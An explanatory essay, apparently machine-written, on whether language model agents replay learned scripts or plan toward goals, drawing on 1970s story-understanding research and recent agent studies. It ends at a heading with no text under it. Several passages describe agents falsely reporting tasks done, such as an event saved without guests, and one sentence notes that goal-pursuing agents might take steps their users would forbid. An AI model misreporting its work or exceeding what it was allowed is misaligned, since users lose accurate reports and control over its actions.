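# Do language model agents follow scripts or pursue goals when a situation is new?

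## Scripts, plans, goals and language model agents

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The model, a neural network that generates text, writes a request to a tool such as a search engine, a file system or a calendar. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. Agents write software, research questions on the web and manage appointments, and a single task can take hundreds of requests.

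When an agent finishes a familiar job, its success doesn't show whether it replayed the steps it had learned as the usual way to do the job or chose each step because it led to the result. The difference matters little to someone who only wants the job done, until something changes. Then an agent that replays steps continues with ones that no longer work, perhaps while reporting success, whereas an agent that works toward the result looks for others. That makes the second agent more useful but also harder to predict, and it might choose steps its user would have forbidden.

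Suppose Ana asks an agent to book an hour with Ben on Thursday at three, in the Cedar room. The agent looks up both calendars, finds the hour free, creates an event with Ben as a guest and Cedar as the location, reads the confirmation and tells Ana that the meeting is booked. These steps look the same whether the agent followed a script or worked them out from the goal.

### Scripts, plans and goals

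The vocabulary for this difference comes from research in the 1970s on programs that could understand stories. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced scripts to account for knowledge of mundane situations and plans to account for general knowledge about new ones. A script is a stored sequence of events for a familiar kind of situation. The standard example is a restaurant meal, which the psychologists Bower, Black and Turner (1979) set out in *Scripts in Memory for Text*. The script has props (tables, a menu, food, a bill, money) and roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner). Its entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money, and its results are that the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, while the owner has more money. The script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and leaving), and within each scene one action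 makes the next possible.

Ana's meeting has the same parts. The organiser and the guest are roles, the calendar and the room are props, and a free hour is an entry condition. The scenes are checking, creating and confirming, and the result is an event that both people can see.

Roger Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* describes a script as a chain that can branch and rejoin at a few crucial points. In a restaurant, a customer may pay the waitress or the cashier, but somebody eats and somebody pays. A script for booking a room could likewise include a branch for when the room is busy. This flexibility makes it harder to tell whether an agent is following a script or pursuing a goal, because an agent that handles an obstacle smoothly may have learned how to handle it as part of the script.

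A plan is a set of steps that an agent works out for the case at hand because it expects them to reach a goal. Schank used a hungry bear to explain how plans differ from scripts. A bear that has always lived near a nest whose bees let it take honey follows a script when it goes to the nest, as it has many times before. A bear new to the woods knows only what it likes to eat, so it has to plan how to find some food, get close to it and take it. If another animal controls the food, the bear first has to deal with that animal by asking, bargaining, threatening or stealing. Whenever a step is blocked, removing the block becomes a new subgoal. If the bear instead retrieves a ready-made plan for getting food, Schank says it has "cheated" and used a script.

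A goal is an outcome that an agent chooses its actions to bring about, changing them when they stop leading to it. Without the requirement that the actions change, we could credit any system with the goal of bringing about whatever it usually brings about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define agents formally, roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. Applying this to Ana's assistant requires a time scale, because the assistant would adapt sooner or later if its developers retrained it after every change to the calendar. Here the question is whether it adapts during the attempt, using what it can find out on the way. The definition does not require the agent to feel or consciously want anything.

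The word "script" has a different meaning in Silvan Tomkins's psychological "script theory", which deals with emotion and personality, and in computing, where an automation script is a file of commands that a computer runs in order.

### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions, some facts about the surroundings and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call. If it responds with a tool call, the program executes the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user with no further tool call.

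In Ana's case, the first prompt contains her request and a definition of the calendar tool, with fields for the title, start time, guests and location. The model writes a call that looks up free hours, and the list comes back as text. With that call and its result now in the prompt, the model writes a second call that creates the event. Codex sends the whole conversation each time, so the prompt grows at every step. When it nears the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

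The software around the model is the harness. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a model without a harness lacks at least memory to carry information from one call to the next and tools to act on the environment. Usage of the word varies a good deal. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) proposes a test with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a limit or an automatic check.

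The harness makes it harder to judge whether an agent is following a script or pursuing a goal. Some harnesses retry failed operations automatically, so apparent persistence can come from a few lines of ordinary code. The prompt also grows to include the agent's earlier actions, which the model can use as evidence about how the calendar works or simply copy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

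Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also distinguishes an agent's trajectory from its outcome. The trajectory is the complete record of an attempt, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the world at the end. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Similarly, Ana has a meeting only if the event exists, includes Ben and is in a room they can use.

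### How an agent learns

In pretraining, the first of its two stages of learning, a language model learns to predict how a document continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting well requires more than a stock of phrases. To continue the worked solution of a multiplication, a model needs the method of multiplication. To continue a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he wants himself, it needs some model of each person's goals. Pretraining can therefore supply material for both scripts and plans, since people have written at length about how meetings usually come about and how somebody got around an obstacle.

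The second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into a useful assistant. For agents, it often begins with examples. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, trains a small model on the trajectories of a teacher model. The small model learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and actions but not the observations returned by the environment. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, describes examples in which reasoning alternates with actions and observations. The developer generated many candidate trajectories and used reward signals to select among them.

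In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. *QUEST* (2026) scores its research agent's full response using a grading scheme specific to the question and a check of the facts against the cited sources. Every part of the attempt then receives the same reward. *Orchard* uses this stage to make its agent better at recovering from errors and exploring alternative paths.

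Whether a model learned by imitation or from rewards does not settle whether it follows scripts or pursues goals. A model that imitates a teacher may learn how to recover from mistakes in general if the teacher's trajectories include recoveries. A model trained on rewards can still learn a script. If the calendar behaves identically in every training task, an agent that always makes the same calls collects the full reward, so training does not favour a planner over it. Rewards for outcomes favour the pursuit of goals only to the extent that training conditions vary enough to make a fixed sequence fail. The amount of this training may also matter. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the scale of post-training increased substantially during 2025, so results from older models should be applied to newer ones with caution.

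### Three changes to one meeting

If nothing unexpected happens, an agent following a script and an agent planning toward a goal book Ana's meeting with the same calls in the same order, so the calls cannot be used to tell them apart. The agent's written reasoning cannot be used to do so either, because training on examples teaches the reasoning along with the actions. An agent can learn to write "I should check that Ben is free" before a lookup because that line usually comes before a lookup in its training examples.

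Now suppose the agent tries to create the event and gets an error because the Cedar room has closed for repairs. An agent that only follows the script sends the same call again, or proceeds to the last scene and tells Ana that the meeting is on. A planner identifies the obstacle, then finds another room or asks Ana whether she would rather move the meeting. But scripts can have branches, and booked or closed rooms are common enough that an agent could have learned a standard response to them. A sensible response is therefore stronger evidence of planning when the error is unusual.

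In another version, the tool works perfectly, but while looking up free hours the agent finds a note from Ana saying that she and Ben have settled everything by phone, so nobody wants the meeting any more. The script follower books it anyway because every step still succeeds. The planner stops or checks with Ana. Psychologists call this kind of change outcome devaluation. Its advantage as a test is that no error message triggers a learned repair. However, a planner will also book the meeting if its goal is a calendar entry rather than the conversation the entry was for.

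The last change is the hardest to notice, because the Cedar room no longer exists but the calendar accepts any text as a location. The script follower enters "Cedar" as the room, receives a confirmation and reports success. A planner that looks at the current list of rooms chooses another. But a planner acts on its beliefs, which can be out of date, and one that has no reason to doubt the room exists will write exactly the same call as the script follower. The case distinguishes the two only if the agent could have found out that the room was gone.

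*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent scheduled an event in a test calendar service, listing the participants under "attendees". The researchers then renamed that field to "guests", and the tool definition that the agent received with its next request showed the new name. The agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the call but ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. Given the same request and definition, an agent without the earlier task wrote "guests" and succeeded. The first agent seems to have followed a script, although an agent pursuing a goal could have made the same mistake by trusting its memory too much.

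### What counts as new

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the new field name caused trouble only for the agent that had relied on the old one. In general, novelty is relative to a strategy, because a change matters only if the strategy depended on what changed. If the office renames the Cedar room "Room 12", an agent that types room names from memory will fail, while one that begins by listing the rooms will hardly be affected. A redesign of the calendar's web page does not affect an agent that sends typed requests, but it may cause one that looks for buttons in screenshots to fail.

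Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, turn this into a definition that experimenters can use. They write a task as an instruction *I*, an environment *E* and a program *G* that grades the outcome. They then take a successful trajectory and look for the assumptions its success depended on. An environmental novelty changes *E* to *E′*, in which one of those assumptions is false, while *I* and *G* stay the same and the task remains solvable. In their example, an agent saves a file in a folder, assuming it can write there. The novelty makes the folder read-only, but the agent can still finish the task, for instance by restoring its write permission.

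Singh and colleagues keep a change only if the original solution now fails and an adapted one succeeds, which ensures that the change affects the strategy. These checks also help sort the versions of Ana's meeting. The closed room and the vanished room qualify as environmental novelties if Ana would accept a different room. If she will accept only Cedar, no solution exists, and the best an agent can do is say so. The unwanted meeting is not an environmental novelty, because the environment still works as before but the outcome has lost its value.

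### Between a script and a goal

Few agents, human or artificial, only follow scripts or only pursue goals. A script can serve a goal. Bower and colleagues describe a hungry person who picks from memory a script that normally ends with a full stomach, then tries to meet its entry conditions, for example by getting some money. A plan can also consist of scripts. Schank described plans as possible combinations of action sequences, each a sort of "mini-script". Following a routine can be sensible, too. Xu and colleagues note that developers increasingly build agents to keep notes and reuse what worked before, on the reasoning that an agent that has called a tool successfully once need not look up how to call it again.

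An agent may choose to book a meeting for a good reason and then book it by rote, or it may follow a fixed outline and adapt every step within it. Script and goal are the two ends of a range, and an agent's place on it can differ between tasks or between steps. If Ana's assistant follows its usual routine until the calendar returns an error and only then works out an alternative, its goal controls what it does after the error. Testing whether the goal also affected the earlier steps would require a different change, one that makes those steps pointless without making them fail.

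## How script theory worked and why its authors moved beyond it

Script theory began with the question of how readers infer events that a story doesn't mention. *The Space Structuring Model* gives the example of a three-sentence story in which Seana goes to a restaurant, orders chicken and leaves a large tip. A reader assumes that she also sits down, eats the chicken, pays and leaves. A program that interprets the sentences one at a time misses these events.

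Roger Schank and his students at Yale first tried to connect sentences by inferring what each event caused or made possible. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalled that this method failed for restaurants. A program cannot work out step by step that somebody who has entered a restaurant will order and pay. People make the connection because they remember these events happening together before. A script stores the whole causal chain, so when a story mentions a few of the events, the program can fill in the rest.

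### How SAM applied a script

To test the idea, Schank's group built SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), which Richard Cullingford described in a 1978 dissertation. An early version had scripts for riding a bus, riding a subway and eating in a restaurant.

SAM first translated each sentence into conceptual dependency, a notation Schank had designed to represent meaning independently of wording. Whether John went, walked or came into Leone's, the translation contained the same basic act of a person moving himself into a restaurant. The scripts consisted of patterns in this notation, with blanks for the people and things that vary from one occasion to the next. When a sentence fitted a pattern, SAM loaded the pattern's script and filled in the blanks, making John the customer and Leone's the restaurant.

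SAM then matched each further sentence against the loaded script, which resolved some ambiguities. "The check came" doesn't specify who brought the check or who received it, but in the restaurant script a waiter brings it to the customer. The script also determined which events SAM looked for next. Once John had ordered, these included cooking, serving, eating and paying, but not leaving, because he had not yet paid.

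SAM inserted the script's default path between two matched events. If John went to Consiglio's and ordered lasagne, the program added that he looked around, saw a free table, walked over and sat down. Other programs used the completed chain of events to write summaries and paraphrases or to answer questions. From a nine-sentence story about a trip to New York, SAM built a chain of 56 main events with 39 further conditions and inferences attached. This took about eight minutes on a PDP-10, a mainframe computer of the time.

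The New York story also shows how SAM handled problems. A thief picks John's pocket on the subway. John eats at Leone's, finds that he cannot pay and has to wash dishes. SAM could follow this because the restaurant script already paired the interference "unable to pay" with the resolution "wash dishes". Since the script required the customer to have money, the program looked for why John had none and found the theft. It processed the theft using a small script-like structure that the programmers had written for unusual events. Scripts also contained abort paths, in which the customer gives up. In another story, John walked out because his hamburger was burnt, and SAM answered that he had not paid, because he was angry and left.

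Bower and colleagues explain that Schank and Abelson sorted such interruptions into obstacles, errors and distractions, each with a usual response. An obstacle removes something the next action requires, as when the menu is in French and the customer asks the waiter to translate. An error is an action with the wrong result. For example, the waitress brings a hot dog instead of a hamburger, and the customer orders the hamburger again. A distraction gives the person a new goal, as when the waiter spills soup and the customer goes off to clean up. SAM could handle an interruption if someone had already programmed it in, or programmed in something sufficiently like it. SAM was therefore doing less problem-solving than it appears to have done when it handled John's empty pocket.

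The default path could also lead SAM to infer too much. Given a story in which John goes to a restaurant, sits down, gets mad and leaves, SAM produced a paraphrase that included the explanation that no waiter had come to the table. That is a sensible guess, but John could also have received bad news by telephone. In a different story, John ordered a lobster, was served quickly and left a large tip. When asked whether he had paid the bill, SAM answered that he had, without saying "probably", although the story had not mentioned payment.

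### Plans for the cases without a script

Schank and Abelson concede in *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, that nobody can put every possible script into a program. Their examples include being told by a teacher that you are getting a B and being stopped by the police for speeding. Someone who is often in these situations may well have scripts for them, but everyone else needs more general ways of planning, like those of the bear that is new to the woods.

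A reader who has no script for a story can still ask what the character is trying to do. Schank says the reader can infer which plan the character is using, why the character chose it, what goal it serves and which other plans the character might try next. Once the reader has identified a goal, they can also ask what it might conflict with and when the character would abandon it. In this account, goals give rise to plans, and plans give rise to scripts, presumably through repetition.

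Robert Wilensky's program PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism), the subject of another Yale dissertation in 1978, understood stories by tracking goals and plans. In a typical story for this approach, a hungry woman named Willa picks up the Michelin guide and gets into her car. Few people have a script that contains both a guidebook and a car, yet the story makes immediate sense. Willa's hunger suggests the goal of eating, and going to a restaurant is one plan for eating. The plan requires her to know where a restaurant is, which explains the guide, and to get there, which explains the car. If the car then failed to start and Willa called a taxi, a reader who tracked her goals could understand why without having seen that sequence of events before.

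Understanding a story through goals and plans requires a larger search than using a script. Hunger can lead to many plans, and picking up a book can serve many goals, so the program has to find a chain that connects the two. A script avoids this search by storing the connection. The two methods suited different stories, so a complete story-reading program needed both and a way to tell when to switch.

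### What people remember

SAM showed that a computer could fill gaps with scripts. Bower and colleagues ran seven experiments, mostly with Stanford students, to find out whether people do too.

The researchers began by asking 161 students to list about twenty things people generally do in one of five situations, such as attending a lecture or visiting a doctor. When they had earlier asked for a boring story about a lecture, people wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. With clearer instructions, the lists agreed closely. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions, and only four were listed by just one person. The most common were being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. This is agreement within a fairly uniform group, since students at one university share a good deal of experience.

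Four of the experiments tested memory. In the first, 18 students read 18 stories of about eight lines each, spent twenty minutes on another task and then wrote down what they remembered. The researchers based the stories on nine general scripts, so a student might read about one, two or three visits to health professionals. When students had read one story from a script, 19% of the actions they recalled belonged to the script but had not appeared in the story. The figure was 31% with two stories and 28% with three.

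The second memory experiment tested recognition. Forty-five students rated sentences from 1 (certain they had not read it) to 7 (certain they had). After one story from a script, sentences that had appeared averaged 5.46. Unstated actions from the script averaged 3.91, far above the 1.71 for other sentences that had not appeared. The average for unstated actions rose to 4.62 after two related stories and 4.81 after three. The students could still tell what they had read from what they had filled in, but less well after reading more related stories.

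Scripts also affected memory for order. Twelve students studied lists of actions in which a few steps were out of place, then tried to put shuffled cards back into the order they had seen. They placed an action correctly half the time if it had been in its usual position, but only 18% of the time if it had not. On average, they moved the misplaced actions nearly halfway back to their usual positions. The effect on reading speed was weaker. People read a line a little faster when it came right after the previous step in the script, but when steps were skipped, the number skipped had no consistent effect.

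The last experiment tested memory for departures from a script. Twenty-four students read six stories about routine activities, each with one obstacle, one error, one distraction and some irrelevant remarks. They later recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the ordinary script actions and 32% of the irrelevant remarks. Among the interruptions, they recalled obstacles most often (60%) and errors least often (42%), although this difference may depend on the stories.

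These results support the claim that people have shared knowledge of routine events and use it to fill gaps in memory. They are weaker evidence about how people act, since the participants read and remembered the routines instead of carrying them out. The experiment on departures also points to a limit of the theory, because a theory of understanding has to explain the unusual part of a story as well as the background. According to Bower and colleagues, a script by itself makes a miserably dull story, and readers treat the interruption as the point. *The Space Structuring Model* similarly objects that people hardly ever tell each other stories like the one about Seana.

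### Where scripts ran into trouble

A program often has to choose a script on little evidence. Bower and colleagues describe a story that starts like a meal in a restaurant but turns out to be about a political fund-raising banquet, or about somebody delivering food. The program must then detect its mistake, discard the script and reinterpret the earlier sentences. Detecting the mistake is hard because the program has been using the script to interpret the sentences that could reveal it.

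Gerald DeJong's program FRUMP ran into the problem with real news stories. It skimmed them using "sketchy scripts", each covering the few most important facts about one kind of event, such as an earthquake or a diplomatic visit. In an often retold case, FRUMP read that the death of a pope had shaken the Western Hemisphere and reported an earthquake there, because the word "shaken" had triggered the wrong script. Without any script, the program would have produced nothing, which would have done less harm than a false report of a disaster.

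Observers of behaviour face the same difficulty, because behaviour alone may suggest a script that the person does not have, or the wrong script. Bower and colleagues point out that a guest at a state dinner who does not know the etiquette can get through the evening by copying the neighbours. In football, a quarterback may pretend to start one play to set up another.

Another problem was the number of scripts needed. SAM's restaurant script took up about 64,000 characters of storage and still had no version for a fast-food restaurant. Schank and Abelson had proposed "tracks", variants of a script for different kinds of occasion, but eating at a school, on a train or at a picnic would each need a track with its own roles and props. It was also unclear how general a script should be. A visit to a cardiologist could be covered by a script about cardiologists, about doctors, about professionals,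 or simply about going somewhere and talking to someone. A more general script covers more cases but predicts less about each one.

Separate scripts also make it hard to apply what one learns in one situation to others. In an example from Bower and colleagues, a person hears at a lecture that saccharin is bad for them. Storing this fact only in the script for attending lectures would be useless, because it has to affect what the person drinks in a bar, puts in coffee and gives away at birthday parties. Either each of those scripts has to change or the fact has to be stored outside them all.

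Scripts can also run at the same time. For example, two businessmen on a train eat dinner, play chess and negotiate a contract. One of them may lose the chess game on purpose to improve the mood for the deal. Each weak move fits the chess script, but he makes it to help the negotiation. A program could easily switch between the scripts, but SAM had no way to represent how the goal of one activity changes the choice of actions in another.

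### Schank replaces the stored script

In *Language and Memory*, Schank gave up the idea that people keep whole scripts in memory. The immediate cause was the finding that people confuse stories about doctor visits with stories about dentist visits. If the mind stored each story with its own script, people should not confuse them.

Schank considered whether both stories might use a broader script for visiting a health professional, but he thought the same problem would recur. People might also confuse a dentist's waiting room with an accountant's, which would call for a script for visiting any office. A script that general would no longer be a record rooted in particular experiences, as the theory had said scripts were. Schank concluded that memory holds no dentist script, at least not as a stored list of events. He admitted that the problem had gone unnoticed because programs like SAM hardly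 remembered anything from one story to the next.

Another reason was that scripts duplicated knowledge. People know a lot about waiting rooms, and it would be wasteful to store it again for every profession that has one. Scripts also could not explain how a single odd experience guides behaviour, because as first conceived they summarised many similar occasions. Legal Seafood, a restaurant in Boston, made customers pay before they ate. Someone who had been there once, and later had to pay early somewhere else, would be reminded of Legal Seafood and use that one visit to predict what would happen next.

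Schank proposed replacing scripts with memory organization packets, or MOPs. A MOP holds what many experiences have in common and provides a sequence of slots that other structures can fill. A visit to the doctor draws on at least five MOPs, including one for visiting a professional's office, one for contracts and one for fixing a problem. The office-visit MOP supplies the waiting room, followed by an empty slot for the help itself. The doctor script is reduced to the part specific to doctors, which fills that slot. A script for a lawyer or a dentist could fill it instead. The contract MOP supplies the bill and the possibility of a lawsuit if the patient does not pay.

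The mind orders these pieces by time and by what each makes possible. The result looks like the old script, but it is temporary, and its parts go back to different places in memory afterwards. That would explain why someone remembers reading a magazine with holes in it but not whether this happened at the doctor's or the dentist's. According to Schank (1981) in *MOPs and Learning*, a MOP orders scenes, and a scene groups actions that share a goal and a time.

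MOPs cover more new situations than scripts do because their pieces can be recombined. A person whose drainpipe overflows can manage without a plumber script by combining other knowledge. General knowledge about fixing problems suggests finding someone who can do the repair and persuading them to come, and knowledge about owning or renting a house suggests who will pay. Choosing the wrong pieces would still leave an agent no better off than choosing the wrong script, and Schank saw categorising a new experience correctly as a major difficulty.

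The evidence for this revision was suggestive. Schank relied mainly on examples of one experience reminding people of another. Bower and colleagues explained their results differently, with a model that kept a general script for visiting health professionals. In that model, each story leaves its own record and also activates the matching steps of the shared script. As the record fades, people use a step's activation to judge whether they read it, but that activation may have come from another story. The confusions are therefore strong evidence against completely separate doctor and dentist scripts, but they fit either a more general script or a set of recombinable parts.

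Under the revised theory, an agent that produces a sequence of actions nobody has seen before may still be using familiar pieces by rote, so a new sequence does not prove that the agent planned it from its goal.

### Planning had its own failures

James Meehan's TALE-SPIN, a story generator from 1976, relied on goals and plans. Meehan gave it characters, facts about their world and procedures for solving problems, and the stories recorded what the characters did to get what they wanted. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.2*, describes two modes in which the reader chose features of the world and a third that fixed them to guarantee a particular story.

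In one story, Joe Bear wants honey and learns from Irving Bird that there is some in a beehive. He asks Henry Bee for it, but Henry refuses. Joe then tells Henry where some flowers are, Henry flies to them, and Joe eats the honey. When asking fails, the program finds another way to get the food, which a fixed sequence cannot do.

*Story Generation and Aviation Incident Representation* (Clark, 1999) describes a later attempt at Boeing to generate accounts of aviation incidents, on the premise that a program that understands incidents should at least be able to invent some. Scripts and story grammars (rules for a story's structure) proved unpromising. A simulation based on TALE-SPIN worked, but only on a toy scale. Incidents are departures from routine, so a simulated world in which events have consequences was a more natural source of them than a script's list of usual steps.

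But TALE-SPIN became best known for its mistakes. In *Off the Beaten Plot*, Montfort and Kusnick quote a story in which Henry Ant slips and falls into a river, and which ends "Gravity drowned." The program's reasoning was sound, but its picture of the world was wrong because Meehan had represented gravity as a character. After pulling Henry into the river, gravity was evidently in the water too and had no way to get out.

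Other mistakes arose because the program passed too little information from one goal to the next. In one story, George Bird decides to answer a question from Arthur Bear out of kindness. The procedure that worked out the answer had no access to that decision, so George tells Arthur an unkind lie. In another story, each step serves the current goal but the sequence makes little sense: Maggie and Joe have sex in Joe's bed, and then Maggie walks through the house and across a valley to sleep in her own.

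A planner can therefore fail in a new situation without following a script, either because its beliefs are false or because it pursues one goal without regard to the others. These failures look different from SAM's. Joe Bear changed his approach when Henry refused, and Maggie's walk correctly solved the problem of getting to her bed. To tell a planning failure from a script failure, we need to know what the agent believed and whether it would have behaved differently with different beliefs.

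### Scripts as hierarchies of goals

Bower and colleagues found reasons to doubt the division drawn so far between scripts as chains of events and plans as structures of goals. They gave 30 students ten stories about routine activities and asked them to mark the boundaries between parts, if they saw any. When the researchers split the students into two halves, the marks from each half matched almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.99 across the ten stories. Each story had three to five major boundaries, and a single action, such as "she waited" or "the doctor examined her", could sum up each part.

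Bower and colleagues read this structure as a tree of goals. Eating out requires getting a table, ordering, eating and paying. Ordering in turn requires getting a menu, reading it and telling the waiter what one wants. Moving up the tree shows why an action is done, and moving down shows how. For example, the customer spoke to the waiter in order to order, and ordered in order to eat. SAM's scripts already contained some of this, since the restaurant script included eating and the resulting change in hunger as its central events.

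A programmer can go further and write the whole restaurant script as input for a hierarchical planner, a program that breaks a large goal into smaller ones until it reaches actions it can carry out. *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* describes such a planner, which works at many levels of detail and orders actions only where necessary. It monitors what happens and can resume planning from the point where an unexpected event upsets the plan. If the menu were missing, the planner would look for another way to find out what the kitchen serves instead of abandoning the meal.

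This weakens the contrast between scripts and plans, because the same stored knowledge can serve as either. Suppose two agents have learned the same steps for booking Ana's meeting. One has stored "enter Cedar" only as the step after "enter the guests", so it has no alternative when Cedar closes. The other has stored it as a way of getting a room, so it can look for a different one. The agents behave identically until the step fails. They differ in whether the reason for a step is available, and used, when the step has to change.

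The students' agreement does not show that people keep those reasons in mind while they act. People dividing a written story into parts have plenty of time to think about what each part is for. Someone may carry out a routine without considering any of the reasons for its steps and still be able to explain every step afterwards.

### What a script follower should get wrong

The Yale programs read or invented stories and did not act in the world, but their difficulties suggest how an agent would fail if it followed stored sequences without using the reasons behind the steps. Each item below is a prediction about any such agent, whether its scripts come from a programmer or from training.

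1. **Wrong script triggered.** If a new situation shares conspicuous features with a familiar one, the agent starts the familiar sequence. It then interprets further information to fit that sequence, so evidence of the mistake has little effect.

2. **Script continued after its purpose has gone.** If the result becomes worthless while every step still works, the agent carries on to the end. Information about the lost purpose changes nothing unless it happens to trigger a stored branch.

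3. **Broken step not repaired.** If a step fails in a way that no stored branch covers, the agent repeats it, skips it or gives up. It does not look for a different way to achieve what the step was for, even when one is within reach.

4. **Unstated events assumed to have happened.** The agent treats the usual events as having taken place without checking, and may include them in its report. This should happen more readily when it has recently handled similar cases.

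5. **No action where no script fits.** If nothing in the situation triggers a script, the agent does nothing useful, even though it can perform each of the actions that a solution would require.

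## The view that agents replay learned scripts

The Yale programmers had to write SAM's scripts by hand, but a language model could learn far more scripts from its training text. Recipes, manuals and support forums describe what people do and in what order, and *How2Everything* (2026) mines the web for such procedures to evaluate and improve models. Pretraining on such text teaches a model which step usually comes next, and post-training adds practice on tasks like the ones users will set. An agent trained this way could do most of its work by finding a familiar sequence and changing the names, dates and other details, so it would rarely need to plan.

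The best-known defender of this view is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who worked on planning long before the current wave of AI. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, attribute the apparent reasoning of agents to "approximate retrieval". A language model builds its answer word by word to resemble the text it learned from, and may blend several sequences from that text, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. To book Ana's meeting in an unfamiliar calendar, a model could blend the procedures of other calendars and take the field names from the tool definition.

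Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models", which write long intermediate text before they answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) apply the same account to these models in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. Developers train the models by reinforcement learning on artificial problems, using a separate program to check their final answers. The group describes this as compiling the checker's signal into the model, so that it makes better guesses from the start, where earlier systems had to make many guesses and test each one. In the podcast episode *Reasoning Models and Planning*, Kambhampati discusses whether this training produces reasoning or "case-based retrieval", which means finding a similar past case and adapting it.

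Reasoning models often write what looks like planning, in which they list options, notice mistakes and go back. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that models imitate every other style of human writing, so they may be imitating this one too. They examined models trained on step-by-step records of A*, a standard search algorithm. The models wrote records in the right format, but many contained steps that A* could not have taken, such as removing an item from a list it was not on. Some of these faulty records still ended in correct answers, and the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. So a model can learn to write what looks like a search without carrying one out. The experiment used specialised models, so it doesn't show how often general-purpose models do this. The group also exempts tool calls from its criticism, since a call has effects outside the model. An agent's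 actions are therefore better evidence of how it works than the reasoning it writes alongside them.

### What models know about scripts

The first attempts to get whole scripts out of language models went badly. Sancheti and Rudinger (2022), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, used 16 prompts to ask BART, T5 and GPT-2 to list the events in everyday activities. BART and T5 produced nothing usable. GPT-2 left out events, repeated them and put them in the wrong order, such as listing serving a cake before putting it in the oven.

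One likely reason is that the models' training text leaves out the same kinds of steps that SAM had to fill in. Sancheti and Rudinger therefore trained the models further on 100 step-by-step descriptions of each of 40 activities. They used other models to correct the order of events and remove irrelevant ones. The scripts improved, though many errors remained.

A year later, language models no longer found ordinary scripts hard to write. In *Distilling Script Knowledge from Large Language Models for Constrained Language Planning*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's InstructGPT write scripts for 100 goals from the how-to site wikiHow, and human judges accepted 97% of them. The figure fell to 69% when the researchers added a constraint, such as making a cake in a microwave, and to 43% when the constraint was a further purpose. When asked how to make a cake for diabetics, InstructGPT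 listed the usual steps in the usual order, including adding sugar.

The sugar is what one would expect from a model that retrieves the cake script and fails to adjust it. But a program that simply fetched the closest wikiHow article got only 34% right, so InstructGPT was doing more than looking up the nearest text. Its accuracy rose to 95% when Yuan and colleagues had it write more than one script for each goal (two were enough) and kept those that matched the goal better than they matched related goals. A cruder filter, which kept only scripts containing the words of the constraint, reached 93%. InstructGPT could therefore usually write a suitable script but did not reliably choose it, which fits Kambhampati's view that such models generate plausible candidates and need something else to test them.

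The researchers also used the method to build CoScript, a set of 55,000 scripts with constraints. According to *ScEdit* (2025), smaller models trained on it have outperformed large general models at writing such scripts. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) describes a different weakness in agents that play people in simulated social situations, such as checking in to a hotel. It argues that each action can be fluent and appropriate while the episode as a whole goes wrong, because the agents lose track of obligations and commitments or never bring the episode to a proper close.

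An agent's failure to finish a routine is hard for the replay view to explain, since a script follower should be best at finishing routines. A defender could answer that a model that rebuilds a sequence piece by piece can lose its place. That may be true, but it makes the view harder to test, because hardly any failure could count against it if sticking too closely to a routine and wandering away from it are both signs of retrieval.

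### Agents that lean on examples

The most direct evidence about agents comes from AlfWorld, a text-based household game. An agent might have to search the cabinets for a spray bottle, take it and put it on the toilet. Verma and colleagues tested ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions. The prompts included two worked examples of the type of task the agent faced.

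Verma and colleagues first replaced the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task. If the agents had relied on those thoughts to plan, they should have done worse. GPT-4 improved from 23% to 37%, and two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four percentage points. The researchers conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little. But this does not hold for Claude Opus, the most successful of the four models with the original prompt, which fell from 57% to 30%.

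Next, the researchers made the examples less like the task by replacing the names of objects with synonyms, changing the goals, or giving examples of a different household task that used many of the same actions. Success dropped sharply. Performance suffered even when the examples involved moving one object and the task involved moving two. These agents seem to have adapted the nearest example rather than learned from the examples how the household worked.

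The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the finding does not carry over directly to agents whose prompts contain instructions and tool definitions but no worked examples. Some developers, though, deliberately build retrieval into the harness. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called SYNAPSE that stores its successful trajectories and looks up similar ones when it gets a new task. JARVIS-1, an agent for long tasks, also keeps a memory of plans that worked. For such agents, the open question is how much the model can change what it retrieves.

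### Blocksworld with the names changed

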